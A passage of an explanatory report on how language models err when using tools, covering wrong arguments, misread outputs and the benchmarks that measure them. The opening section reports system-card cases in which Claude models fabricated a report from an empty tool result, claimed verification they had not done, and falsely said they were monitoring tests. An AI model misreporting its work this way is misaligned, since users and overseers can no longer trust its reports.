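The case of spurious code is less convincing as evidence of pressure, because GPT-4o could have made the same mistake without any hint. The problem involved a row of red and blue lava lamps, some of them switched on. The program mishandled how two events depended on each other and returned 0.5, the suggested answer, instead of 7/20.

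### Reports from developers in 2026

Developers now publish some of their own models' failures in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. These failures come from ordinary work, without planted misleading hints or answer keys. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises several examples from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 and attributes them to another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a tool returned nothing and the model fabricated an elaborate report. This was neither a misreading nor an override, since there was no output to misread or replace. In another, the model labelled claims as verified in the live system when it had not verified them.

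Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 prints longer extracts. An Anthropic researcher asked Claude which model had produced the transcripts in a dataset. The documentation named Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher doubted it and told Claude to send a subagent, a separate copy of Claude, to investigate a particular run. The subagent reported that it could not establish the answer from that run and offered Opus 4.7 as a guess. Claude then checked a few side issues and told the researcher that the transcripts came from Opus 4.7, claiming to have verified this itself. A colleague later confirmed that the documentation was right.

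Subagents can make mistakes, but this one had correctly reported that the name was a guess. Claude repeated the name accurately and left out only the warning. A search for wrong numbers would miss this kind of misreading. The investigation also left the researcher worse off than the documentation had.

In a much longer session with several failures, a user asked Claude to watch a set of proposed code changes and fix any that failed their automated tests. Claude repeatedly said it was monitoring them when it had either not started a monitoring agent or the agent had already stopped. At one point Claude was checking the wrong source of test results, so it described failed tests as pending. This was a wrong argument like the tunnel program's, since the status was presumably accurate for the source Claude had queried. After a correction, Claude wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring, then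 broke it several times. More than 2,700 turns into the session, the user asked whether it was really watching, and Claude admitted that it wasn't.

In a third session, a user wanted to run a security scan to check the billing record it would generate. Claude spent a long time getting the scan to work, reported that it had finished and asked whether the user needed anything else. It never opened the billing record, although it had access to it.

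These cases are good evidence that the failures still happened in 2026, in a model far more capable than GPT-4, and the extracts show in detail how they happened. They can't show how common the failures are. Anthropic drew its five examples from problems that people had flagged by hand in about 5,600 sessions, but doesn't say how many problems they flagged in total. It also chose the examples to show where the model falls short of a human researcher. People can flag only the errors they notice, too. The researcher with the dataset found the error by asking a colleague, and a less suspicious user might have missed it.

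To measure how often models make an error, a developer has to run many tests that invite the same error and count the results. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 with prompts that request a tool the model doesn't have. Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on avoiding invented responses, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. This test resembles the case of the fabricated report, but no tool runs in it, so it doesn't measure how models treat a correct output. OpenAI has published error rates for whole answers. Recent models gave incorrect information in up to 5.8% of responses with web browsing and 10.9% without. Browsing appears to help, but the 5.8% could include errors from poor searches, misread pages, ignored pages and pages that were wrong.

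## Wrong arguments: benchmarks that score each call against an answer key

To measure how often models send a tool the wrong request, researchers collect user questions, attach one or more tools to each, and usually write the correct call for every question as a reference. Then they count how many of a model's calls match. The resulting rates depend on what the researchers accept as a match.

### Comparing, running and judging calls

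The method that needs the least computing is to compare the model's call with the reference without running anything. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used collection of tool-calling tests, scores many of its questions this way. Software breaks the call into its parts and checks the tool's name and each argument. For the loan, it would look for `loan_schedule` with 10000, 0.05 and 3. This method always scores the same call the same way and identifies the faulty argument, but it can reject a correct call that the researchers didn't anticipate.

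A trace from a mathematics benchmark shows how different a correct call can be. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the worked solutions of competition problems into more than 12,000 small Python tools. In some tests they took away the tools made for a problem and offered only tools made for other problems. One question asked how many vertical asymptotes the graph of *y* = 1/(*x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x* − 1) has. GPT-4o-mini chose a tool that solves equations of the form

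*ax*/(*x* − *b*) + (*cx*² + *d*)/*x* = *k*

and passed −8, −1, 1, −1 and −4 for the five constants. Neither −8 nor −4 appears in the question, but multiplying out the equation gives exactly *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x* − 1 = 0. The tool returned the single root 1, and the model correctly answered that there is one asymptote. It's hard to imagine a researcher writing that call into an answer key. GPT-4o-mini got credit because Choi and colleagues scored the final answer.

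A second method is to run the calls and check what they did. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 office and technical tasks that use 32 real applications, with a script for each task that checks the state of the software at the end. In one task, the model has to download students' homework from email, run each Python file and enter a grade of 10 or 0. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The script accepts any sequence of calls that leads to the right grades. If a model graded an old version, the script could detect the wrong grade but not which call caused it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the original test, completed 38.6% of the tasks, but this figure doesn't separate wrong arguments from other kinds of failure. Each task also took a graduate student four to six hours to set up.

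Running a call without checking the content of the result is a much weaker test. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese-language benchmark in which several models proposed calls for the answer key. Software checked each call's format and ran it, and other models judged whether the arguments and the result suited the request. When the researchers removed the models' judgement, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%. The wrongly accepted calls were well-formed and ran, but returned irrelevant results.

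The third method uses a language model as the judge. For PluginEval, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the user's request, the reference call and the call under test, and asked whether the two calls' arguments meant the same thing. The judge could accept a different name for the same place or a different way of writing the same number. It had to be strict about time, so a range of dates did not match a single date. It also had to compare the call with the reference rather than accept any call that looked plausible.

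Judges make mistakes too. Three human reviewers checked 100 calls that the judge had marked as having a wrong argument, and agreed with 93, 92 and 88 of the verdicts. They also checked 100 responses that it had marked correct, and agreed with 95, 99 and 95. If those proportions hold for Claude Opus 4.6, the judge wrongly marked down about 1.7% of the requests that needed a call and wrongly passed about 2.5%. These mistakes would mostly cancel out in the total.

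Every comparison with a reference also depends on a correct answer key. The same reviewers accepted the arguments in 96.4% to 98.0% of a sample of PluginEval's reference calls. A fault rate of 2% to 4% hardly matters when models fail a third of the questions, but it could account for a large part of the apparent errors on an easier test, where the best models fail fewer than one question in ten.

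### Which wrong arguments are silent

A clinical calculator is a good example because it applies a fixed formula to values that someone has to find in a patient's notes. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. It subtracts the patient's age from 140, multiplies by weight in kilograms, divides by 72 times the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, and reduces the result by 15% for women.

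The rows below use an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0. The right answer is 59.5 millilitres per minute. In each row, the calculator works correctly and the model makes one mistake.

| Error | What the model passes | Result (mL/min) | Silent or loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Age 60 instead of 70 | 68.0 | Silent |
| Wrong date | A creatinine level of 1.4 from three months ago | 42.5 | Silent |
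| Wrong unit | A weight of 159, which is in pounds | 131.4 | Silent |
| Invented value | 60 kg, because the notes give no weight | 49.6 | Silent |
| Missing field | No sex, so the calculator assumes a man | 70.0 | Silent if the field is optional, loud if it is required |
| Wrong type | The word "seventy" for the age | None | Loud |

A doctor would probably question 131.4 in a woman of 70. The other four results, which range from 42.5 to 70.0, are believable. Some drugs need a lower dose when clearance falls below a threshold in that range, so a believable error could change the prescription.

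Albayaydh and colleagues summarise a study called NoisyToolBench, in which users left out information that the tool required. Models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. The study attributes this to training on next-word prediction, which seems reasonable, since a plausible value is a likely continuation of a half-written call. Inventing a value also hides the error, because the tool would have rejected the call if the model had left the field blank.

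Missing optional fields are easy to overlook because the tool returns no error. Redis, a database that keeps data in memory, has a command for storing a value with an optional expiry time. In *Agent Seer*, a study of automatically written test cases by Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), a model often left out the expiry time in scenarios that called for temporary storage. The command would return a success message, and the data would stay in the database indefinitely.

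Counting error messages is therefore a poor way to compare models. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls raised errors during execution and how many tasks it completed. They suggest the messages may help a model understand how the tool works. For most models, though, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them. Hard tasks probably produce more error messages and more failures, so this doesn't show that the messages did harm.

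### Simple calls: 18 open models on BFCL

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of error types in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They ran 18 models that anyone can download on 750 BFCL questions each, to collect data for detectors that look for bad calls in a model's internal activations. Of these questions, 550 required one call to the only tool on offer, and 200 required the model to choose among several tools. BFCL's checking software put every response into one of seven categories. The table gives the results for six of the models, in per cent.

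| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type | Missing argument | Invented tool or argument name | Unnecessary call | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 83.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
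| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1 | 7.2 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 13.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 52.1 |

Wrong values were the most common error in 13 of the 18 models, including the four largest. The best model, watt-tool-70B, gave a wrong value in about 31 of its 750 responses, and these made up nearly half of its errors. Yeats and colleagues point out that standard logging software might not record such errors, because the value has the correct type.

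The wrong-value column is misleading on its own. Over half of the responses from gemma-3-1b-it, the weakest model, were unreadable, so the software couldn't check them for wrong values. As a result, the model appears to make fewer value errors than Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. A fairer measure, assuming that the software checks values last, counts only the responses that were either correct or wrong in a value alone. On that measure, gemma-3-1b-it got a value wrong in 21% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 12%, Hermes-3 in 7% and watt-tool-70B in 4%.

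Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct share the same base model, and Hermes-3's developers trained it specifically for tool use. Hermes-3 made far fewer type errors than Llama, 5.1% against 37.1%. Its value errors look almost as frequent as Llama's in the table, but by the fairer measure they were a little over half as frequent. Tool training may therefore have reduced both kinds of error, but the models differ in other ways, and one pair is not enough to be sure.

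Questions with Java or JavaScript tools made up a fifth of the test but accounted for 48 of the best model's 66 remaining errors. The model was right on 97.5% of the questions with a single Python tool, but on only 65% of those with Java tools and 74% of those with JavaScript tools. Most of the other 17 models had a similar gap. The models may have had trouble writing values in Java's notation, or the scoring software may have been too strict about notation. Yeats and colleagues don't break down the types of error by programming language, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the overall score of 91.2% probably underestimates how well the best model would do with ordinary Python tools.

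The 750 questions are also the easy part of BFCL. Xu and colleagues ran BFCL themselves on much stronger models, for comparison with PluginEval, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.7% and GPT-5.4 68.6%. These figures, which are not from the public leaderboard, don't show that watt-tool-70B is better than Claude, because BFCL also includes long conversations and requests for which the right response is not to call a tool. Albayaydh and colleagues note that models do much worse when they have to keep track of information over several turns. A BFCL score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the benchmark it covers.

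### Harder requests: half of the argument errors are about time

PluginEval is the best available evidence on argument errors in strong recent models. It contains 2,500 requests that need at least one call and 500 that look as if they need a particular tool but don't. Xu and colleagues defined difficulty by the number of inferences the model needs to make the right call, from none for an easy request to at least two for a hard one. The model succeeds only if it makes every required call and gets all the arguments right.

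The table gives errors as a percentage of requests that needed a call. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out requests where the model missed a required call.

| Model | Missed call | Wrong time | Missing argument | Other wrong value | All argument errors | Argument errors when no call was missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 17.1 | 25.8 |
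| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 20.9 | 27.6 |

In every model, about half of the argument errors concerned time. To convert "last week" into dates, a model must know today's date, decide which day a week starts on and write down both ends of the range. A search for the wrong week returns real results for that week, so these errors are normally silent. Their share may be large partly because the judge was strict about time but could overlook small differences in other arguments.

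GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of argument errors in the fifth column, partly because it often made no call and so had no arguments to get wrong. When requests with missing calls are left out, it drops from first place to fourth, so the original ranking doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is the most accurate with arguments. The new comparison still isn't quite fair, because the models missed calls on different requests, and the ones GPT-5.4 missed may have been harder than average.

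These rates are several times higher than the ones from BFCL's simple questions, even though the models are much stronger. The most likely explanation is that the requests are harder. The five models succeeded on 74.5–93.9% of easy requests and 2.8–10.8% of hard ones. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results with 60% easy requests instead of 40%, and half as many hard ones, argument errors fell from 17–21% to 8–12%. So neither range is the models' general error rate. To estimate how often a model would send wrong arguments in a particular product, a developer would need to know how much the model must infer from users' requests.

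### What Agent Seer and ToolMATH add

*Agent Seer* reports 223 failures in values, compared with 35 in format, 31 in type and 11 in names. These are mistakes in a machine-written answer key, so they don't describe agents at work, even though they look like the most striking evidence that values are the weak point. Karumuri and colleagues gave a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the descriptions of the tools on seven servers and had it write test scenarios, each with a user's request and the calls a good agent should make. A larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored how well the calls fitted the request.

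The category counts are less exact than they look. According to the paper, each faulty record counts once, under its lowest score. But the six categories add up to 360, and only about 227 of the 391 records had imperfect arguments, so some records must have counted more than once. The judge was also told to lower several scores for the same mistake, so a wrong value lowered the scores for type and format too. This would inflate the smaller categories, which suggests that value errors lead by at least as much as the published counts show. A second judge from a different company found about the same number of value errors, but no human checked either judge.

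With those reservations, *Agent Seer* found the same kind of remaining mistake as BFCL and PluginEval. Only 3 of 893 calls named a tool that didn't exist. All three were real commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, that the server didn't offer. Models had much more trouble with tools that have many arguments. The Git tools had 11.2 on average, nearly all of them optional. An argument called `ref` appears in seven of the tools with different meanings, which a format check can't distinguish. In one tool it sets where a list of changes starts, and in another it names the version to compare against.

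The study also shows a risk of generating answer keys automatically. Karumuri and colleagues intend their scenarios to test other agents, with the written calls as the reference. By their own judge's scores, 58% of the records had some fault in their arguments. Many of these faults may be minor, but an agent that made a better call than the reference could lose marks for it.

For ToolMATH, Choi and colleagues sampled 100 failed runs per model and labelled every error in each by hand. They separate a "formatting error", in which the call breaks the tool's rules, from a "wrong parameter value", in which the types are valid but the values are incorrect or irrelevant. The second label includes using the wrong constant from the problem or the wrong result from an earlier call. The software that runs the tools rejects a badly formatted call with an error message but executes a call with a wrong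 value, so the two labels correspond closely to loud and silent errors. One run can carry several labels, so the counts show how often each error appears in failed runs, not how often it caused the failure.

ToolMATH is a weak test of how well the strongest models choose arguments, because they rarely need the tools. With only the right tools available, GPT-5 answered 99.2% of the problems correctly but made a valid tool call on 3.9% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 5.4%, and Claude 4.6 on 65.6%. GPT-4o-mini used the tools on 86.4% of the problems and got 57.9% right. High accuracy on a tool benchmark may only mean that the model didn't need the tools, so a benchmark needs to score the calls as well as the answers.

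### Programs as arguments

When a model writes code, the whole program is the argument, and it can be wrong in far more ways than a call with three values. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so researchers generally run the program and score its result rather than compare the code with a reference.

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 14 tasks that a program can solve. They compared seven ways of getting a model to answer in code, in words or in a mix of both, and none was best on every task. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's write much better code, but two of the tasks still show something general about what running code guarantees.

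In the first task, the model multiplies two numbers. The program is hard to get wrong because it's a single line that copies the question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote code for all but the simplest multiplications and got every answer right. GPT-4o, a stronger model, made mistakes on numbers of medium length because it chose to work through the multiplication in words instead of writing code.

The second task is Game 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine a given set of numbers into 24. The interpreter is just as reliable here, but the program has to contain a method for finding the answer. When Chen and colleagues instructed the models to use code, the models always did, but they performed as badly as when they answered in words, or worse. Their programs often resembled reasoning in words, calculating and checking some values but doing little to find a solution. GPT-3.5 beat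 GPT-4o-mini on this task, apparently because it wrote fewer programs of this kind.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and each must appear once. A useful program tries every order and every combination of operations until it finds (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24. A program that resembles reasoning in words might evaluate one idea, 4 × 8 − 8, and print 24. Python does this arithmetic correctly, but the model chose an expression that leaves out the 7, and the program doesn't check that every number is used.

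In the extreme case, a model could work out the answer without code and then write a program that only prints it. For the loan, `print(1500)` would run without error and output 1500. The log would show a successful call whose output matches the final answer, but running the code would have verified nothing. Chen and colleagues describe programs that do at least some calculation, so their study isn't evidence that models often do this. But it does show that the number of times a model runs code is a poor measure of how much of the work the code did.

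The researchers give two other reasons why code can do worse than words. First, some tasks require a program that does several things at once, such as checking constraints, searching for a good plan and simulating the result, and the models rarely got every part right. On a task called BoxLift, one model wrote a program that never finished, while its answer in words was partly correct. Second, writing in code seems to restrict a model's reasoning, for example in questions about dates. A program that never finishes is easy to notice, because the researchers stopped every program after 30 seconds, but a program based on a misunderstanding of the dates would finish normally.

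### Formal statements as arguments

With a proof assistant, the argument is the formal statement, which the model often has to translate from a problem in ordinary language. A valid proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in that statement.

The loan makes this concrete. Lean would accept a proof of each of these three statements:

- 10,000 × (105/100)³ − 10,000 = 1,576.25, with ordinary fractions
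- 10,000 × (5/100) × 3 = 1,500, with ordinary fractions
- 10,000 × (5/100) × 3 = 0, with whole numbers

Only the first statement expresses the user's question. The second is true, but it leaves out interest on interest. The third is true because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 5/100 is 0. This is a documented rule, not a fault in Lean, and the model would have to specify fractions to avoid it. The error is similar to the one in which the calculator rounded a monthly interest rate to 0.00, except that here the wrong result comes with a proof.

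A model translating a problem for a proof assistant may accidentally include two contradictory assumptions, such as a rate that is both zero and greater than zero. Any conclusion then follows, so the proof assistant would certify that the total interest is $1,576.25 and also that it is $7. An easy proof of a hard theorem can be a sign of this, but the contradiction may be hard to see if the assumptions are far apart in a long statement.

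An unfaithful statement is harder to catch than a wrong program when the task is to prove something. If the task has a numerical answer, researchers can compare the final number with the answer key, as Liu and Ran did with their Lean programs. A request to prove a theorem has no final number. Researchers could compare the model's formal statement with a reference, but two faithful translations may look completely different. One might define the total interest as the sum of three yearly amounts, and another might use the compound interest formula. Someone can use the proof assistant to try to prove that the two statements are equivalent, but this requires a correct reference statement, which nobody has written for a new problem.

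A person or another model still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the original question, which is the one part the proof assistant can't do. This is less work than checking the whole proof, which may be hundreds of times longer. However, a model doing this check may share the misunderstanding of the model that wrote the statement. Neither BFCL nor PluginEval includes formalisation tasks, so their error rates don't measure how often models formalise a theorem incorrectly.

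## Misread outputs: tests that hand the model a correct result and ask what it says

Benchmarks that score calls stop when the tool replies. To test what happens next, researchers run the tool themselves, put its true output in the prompt and ask a question that the output answers. For the loan, they would paste in the three-year table and ask for the total interest. The model makes no call, so an answer of $551.25 can't come from a wrong argument. An override is also unlikely if the model couldn't answer the question from memory, such as how many rooms a hotel has left.

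### Questions about hotel rooms, flights and shoes

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models this way. They collected real responses from six online services that cover hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The responses are in JSON, a text format that nests labelled values inside lists and other labelled values, and their average length ranges from 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The researchers wrote 50 question templates, each with a program that finds the right answer, and produced 1,298 questions of three types:

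- Extractive questions (580) ask for a single value, such as the floor area of a named type of room.
- Filtering questions (394) ask for every entry that meets a condition, such as all the hotels with free parking.
- Aggregation questions (324) combine entries, for example by counting the shoes available in black.

Each model answered the questions both directly from the text and by writing a Python program to process it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models when the prompt also included a schema, which lists the fields in the response and their types.

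| Model | Method | Extractive | Filtering | Aggregation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 90.5 | 41.9 | 45.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | Program | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct | 95.7 | 44.7 | 56.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Program | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Direct | 31.6 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Program | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 | 83.2 |

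GPT-4o's best result in any set-up was about 77%. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, got the highest score in the main comparison, 83.2%, by writing programs.

Some of these errors are not misreadings. The scoring ignored differences in capitals, spacing and list order, but it marked an answer wrong if the model added an explanation. GPT-oss-120b surely didn't misread the output in all 394 filtering questions. It may have hit the 1,000-token limit on each response or added extra text to its answers. Another reasoning model wrote an average of 1,044 characters on about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged 6. But even under the most lenient scoring, in which a language model compared the meaning of each response with the correct answer, every model scored well below 90%.

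Kate and colleagues also examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The models often found the right label in the wrong record, such as the area of a different room. They also confused labels with similar meanings. For example, one hotel service returns the fields `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, which have different values.

In another case, the model had to give the arrival airport of flight 1406. The record described a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. It gave Stockholm as the arrival airport for the whole journey and listed the two flights separately further down. The model answered Stockholm, but flight 1406 was the first flight, which landed in Helsinki.

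### Longer outputs

To test the effect of length, the researchers merged records into outputs of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% over that range and Mistral-large's by 91%. At 80,000 tokens, the researchers also moved the record containing the answer to each of eight positions. Models tended to do better when it was near the end, with a difference of 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large. Longer outputs also contained more records that resembled the right one, so the models may have struggled with the similar records as much as with the length.

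Most of a long output is usually irrelevant to the task. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates that agents later refer to only 27% of the tokens in their tool outputs. When Kate and colleagues removed everything that wasn't needed to answer a question, the outputs shrank to about a twelfth of their length and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points. They used the answer-finding program to decide what to keep, so a developer could gain at most this much by trimming.

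### Reading the answer or writing a program to find it

Having the model write a program changes where it can make mistakes. The next table shows how GPT-4o's answers changed when it wrote programs instead of reading directly. "Lost" means the direct answer was right and the program's was wrong, and "gained" means the reverse.

| Question type | No change | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 85% | 14% | 1% |
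| Filtering | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Aggregation | 58% | 2% | 40% |
| All | 73% | 9% | 18% |

Programs help with filtering and aggregation because Python can check every record and count accurately. For extraction, a model that reads the output directly only has to find one label and copy the value next to it. A program has to follow the nesting exactly and allow for how the service stores each value, such as a price stored as text that begins with "USD".

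With this approach, the model has to write a second call instead of reading a long output. The program's output is short and easy to read back. But if the program looks up `name` when the question is about `room_name`, Python will run it correctly and return the wrong value. Almost all the programs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ran without error, so nearly all their wrong answers came with no error message.

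The advantage of programs may be smaller for models that reason before they answer. Kate and colleagues repeated the comparison, but told the models to think step by step and accepted responses that had extra text around the right answer. Direct reading then beat programs for 8 of the 15 models on filtering and 10 of the 15 on aggregation. This scoring favors long answers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that code is always better for these questions.

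### Reading tests on 2026 models

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests on newer models use different questions, so they can't show how much reading has improved, but they show that strong models still misinterpret correct results. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro a user's question and the result of a search that had already run. One version of each result used the kind of wording that had caused trouble in the archive's software, and the other stated the result's limits clearly.

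One search for documents from 1920 fetched only the first 20 of the archive's 4,772, and the tool's output began with "Found 20 document(s)". In cases like this, 62% of answers claimed more than the search supported, for example that the archive held only 20 such documents. No answers did so when the output gave the full total. In another set of cases, the tool searched only the first million characters of a document, found nothing and reported that it had searched the full text. Every answer overstated the search, compared with 8% when the output stated the limit. For page numbers that were only estimates, clear wording reduced the errors from 100% to 20%.

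Most of these errors occurred because the first version of the tool output left out information the model needed, so they aren't strictly misreadings. A second model that sees only the same text can't supply the missing information. When Jeffries showed three models 30 false answers next to the unclear outputs and asked whether the outputs supported them, the models accepted all 30 every time, but they rejected all 30 when shown the clear outputs.

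Clear wording did little to prevent a fourth kind of error. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately. The user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number and a link. Even when the output labelled the number as a document number, 94% of the 120 answers were wrong, mostly because the model presented it as a scan number. The other 7 correctly said that the output contained no scan number. The 94% isn't a general rate, because the questions implied that the output contained a scan number and all eight cases came from the same archive. But nearly every document number in this archive is also the number of an unrelated scan. If the model used the document number as a scan number in its next call, the misreading would become a wrong argument that produces no error message.

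### How often misreadings cause longer tasks to fail

In ordinary use, a model may read a dozen outputs before it answers, and it can check a doubtful value with another call. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 tasks that use 220 real tools, such as databases, search engines and calculators. They scored the final answers against lists of facts. A language model then read the trace of each failed task, compared it with a correct solution and chose the main cause from 11 categories.

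Three of the categories are most relevant here. In a malformed call, the model calls the right tool with wrong or missing arguments. In "response misparsing", the tool returns valid data but the model reads the wrong row or field. In "faulty synthesis", the model has the right outputs but combines or interprets them wrongly. The first column below gives the percentage of tasks each model failed, and the next three give the percentage of those failures in each category. The last column, calculated from the others, gives misparsing as a percentage of all tasks.

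| Model | Tasks failed | Malformed call | Misparsing | Faulty synthesis | Misparsing, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 17.8 | 5.2 | 11.7 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.4 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
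| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.5 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| o3 Pro | 55.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| All 20 models | 34.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 2.6 |

Misparsing and malformed calls were about equally common as the main cause of failure. The last column is better for comparing models because it reflects how many tasks each one failed. Misparsing accounts for nearly the same share of failures in o3 Pro as in Claude Opus 4.7, but o3 Pro failed far more tasks, so it misparsed an output in over twice as many. Even that comparison understates how often o3 Pro misreads the outputs it receives, because it made no tool call in 40% of its failed tasks and so had no output to misread in them.

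The 7.6% figure probably understates misreading. Bandi and colleagues' example of faulty synthesis is a model that averages the wrong column, which is hard to distinguish from reading the wrong field. Their example for another category, invented facts, is a model that writes 54,000 when the tool returned 45,000. If every failure in all three categories involved a misreading, the total would be 23.7% of failures, or about 8% of tasks. The true figure is likely in between.

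These categories also don't separate out results that the model read correctly and then ignored, whereas *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists misread and ignored outputs separately.

Even 8% is much lower than the error rates in Kate and colleagues' test. The models are newer, and they can look again or use a calculator. The scoring was also more forgiving, since a model could pass even if it left out some facts or misread a number by up to 5%.

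### A rounding error, line by line

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues gave models PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, and 158 multiple-choice questions. Small numerical errors count in this test because most of the wrong options differ from the right one only in the last digit. PHREEQC writes a long report that gives each value to the same precision as the options. A model can also choose values for PHREEQC to print with more digits in a second file.

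One question asked for the pH (a measure of acidity) of water with some sulfuric acid added. The options were A) 2.750, B) 2.751, C) 2.748 and D) 2.745. These are the relevant lines from GPT-5.1's attempt.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Input: add 0.001 moles of acid to pure water and write the pH to `sel.out` | The call is correct |
| Reply: a list of files, and an index to the report | The report is ready to open |
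| `sel.out`, first row: pH 6.99738 | The water before the acid |
| `sel.out`, second row: pH 2.75065 | The value that the question asks for |
| Answer: A | GPT-5.1 dropped the last two digits |
| Report, line 120: pH = 2.751 | The right answer, which GPT-5.1 never opened |

GPT-5.1 chose the correct row and column, then truncated the number instead of rounding it to 2.751. In a similar case, a model wrote that the simulation "gives pH = 2.75065, which rounds to 2.750".

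When rounding a value gave the right option but truncating it gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35. Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to round correctly did not help, but telling them to take the value from the report did. When the software put the report into the prompt, the three GPT models answered correctly in 94% to 99% of the runs in which they saw the right value.

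Zhang and colleagues also tested reading separately from calculation. They stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued each run in two ways. The model answered 71.2% correctly when it received the report, and 61.8% when it received only an index and had to open the files. The simulation was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the software delivered the output.

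A pH error of 0.001 would rarely matter outside a test like this. Cutting numbers short explains most of GPT-5.2's loss but only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's. Some of the other wrong answers were more serious, because the model's own file contained a different quantity from the one requested, such as the logarithm of a concentration-like measure, and the model answered with that.

### Error messages, empty results and missing text

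Error messages are also outputs that a model has to interpret. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) includes them in its category for misinterpreted outputs, along with ordinary results and status messages. In MCP-Atlas, 10.3% of failures occurred mainly because the model couldn't recover from an error and, for example, repeated the same call or gave up. In some of these cases the model may have understood the message but not known what else to try, so the figure doesn't measure misreading.

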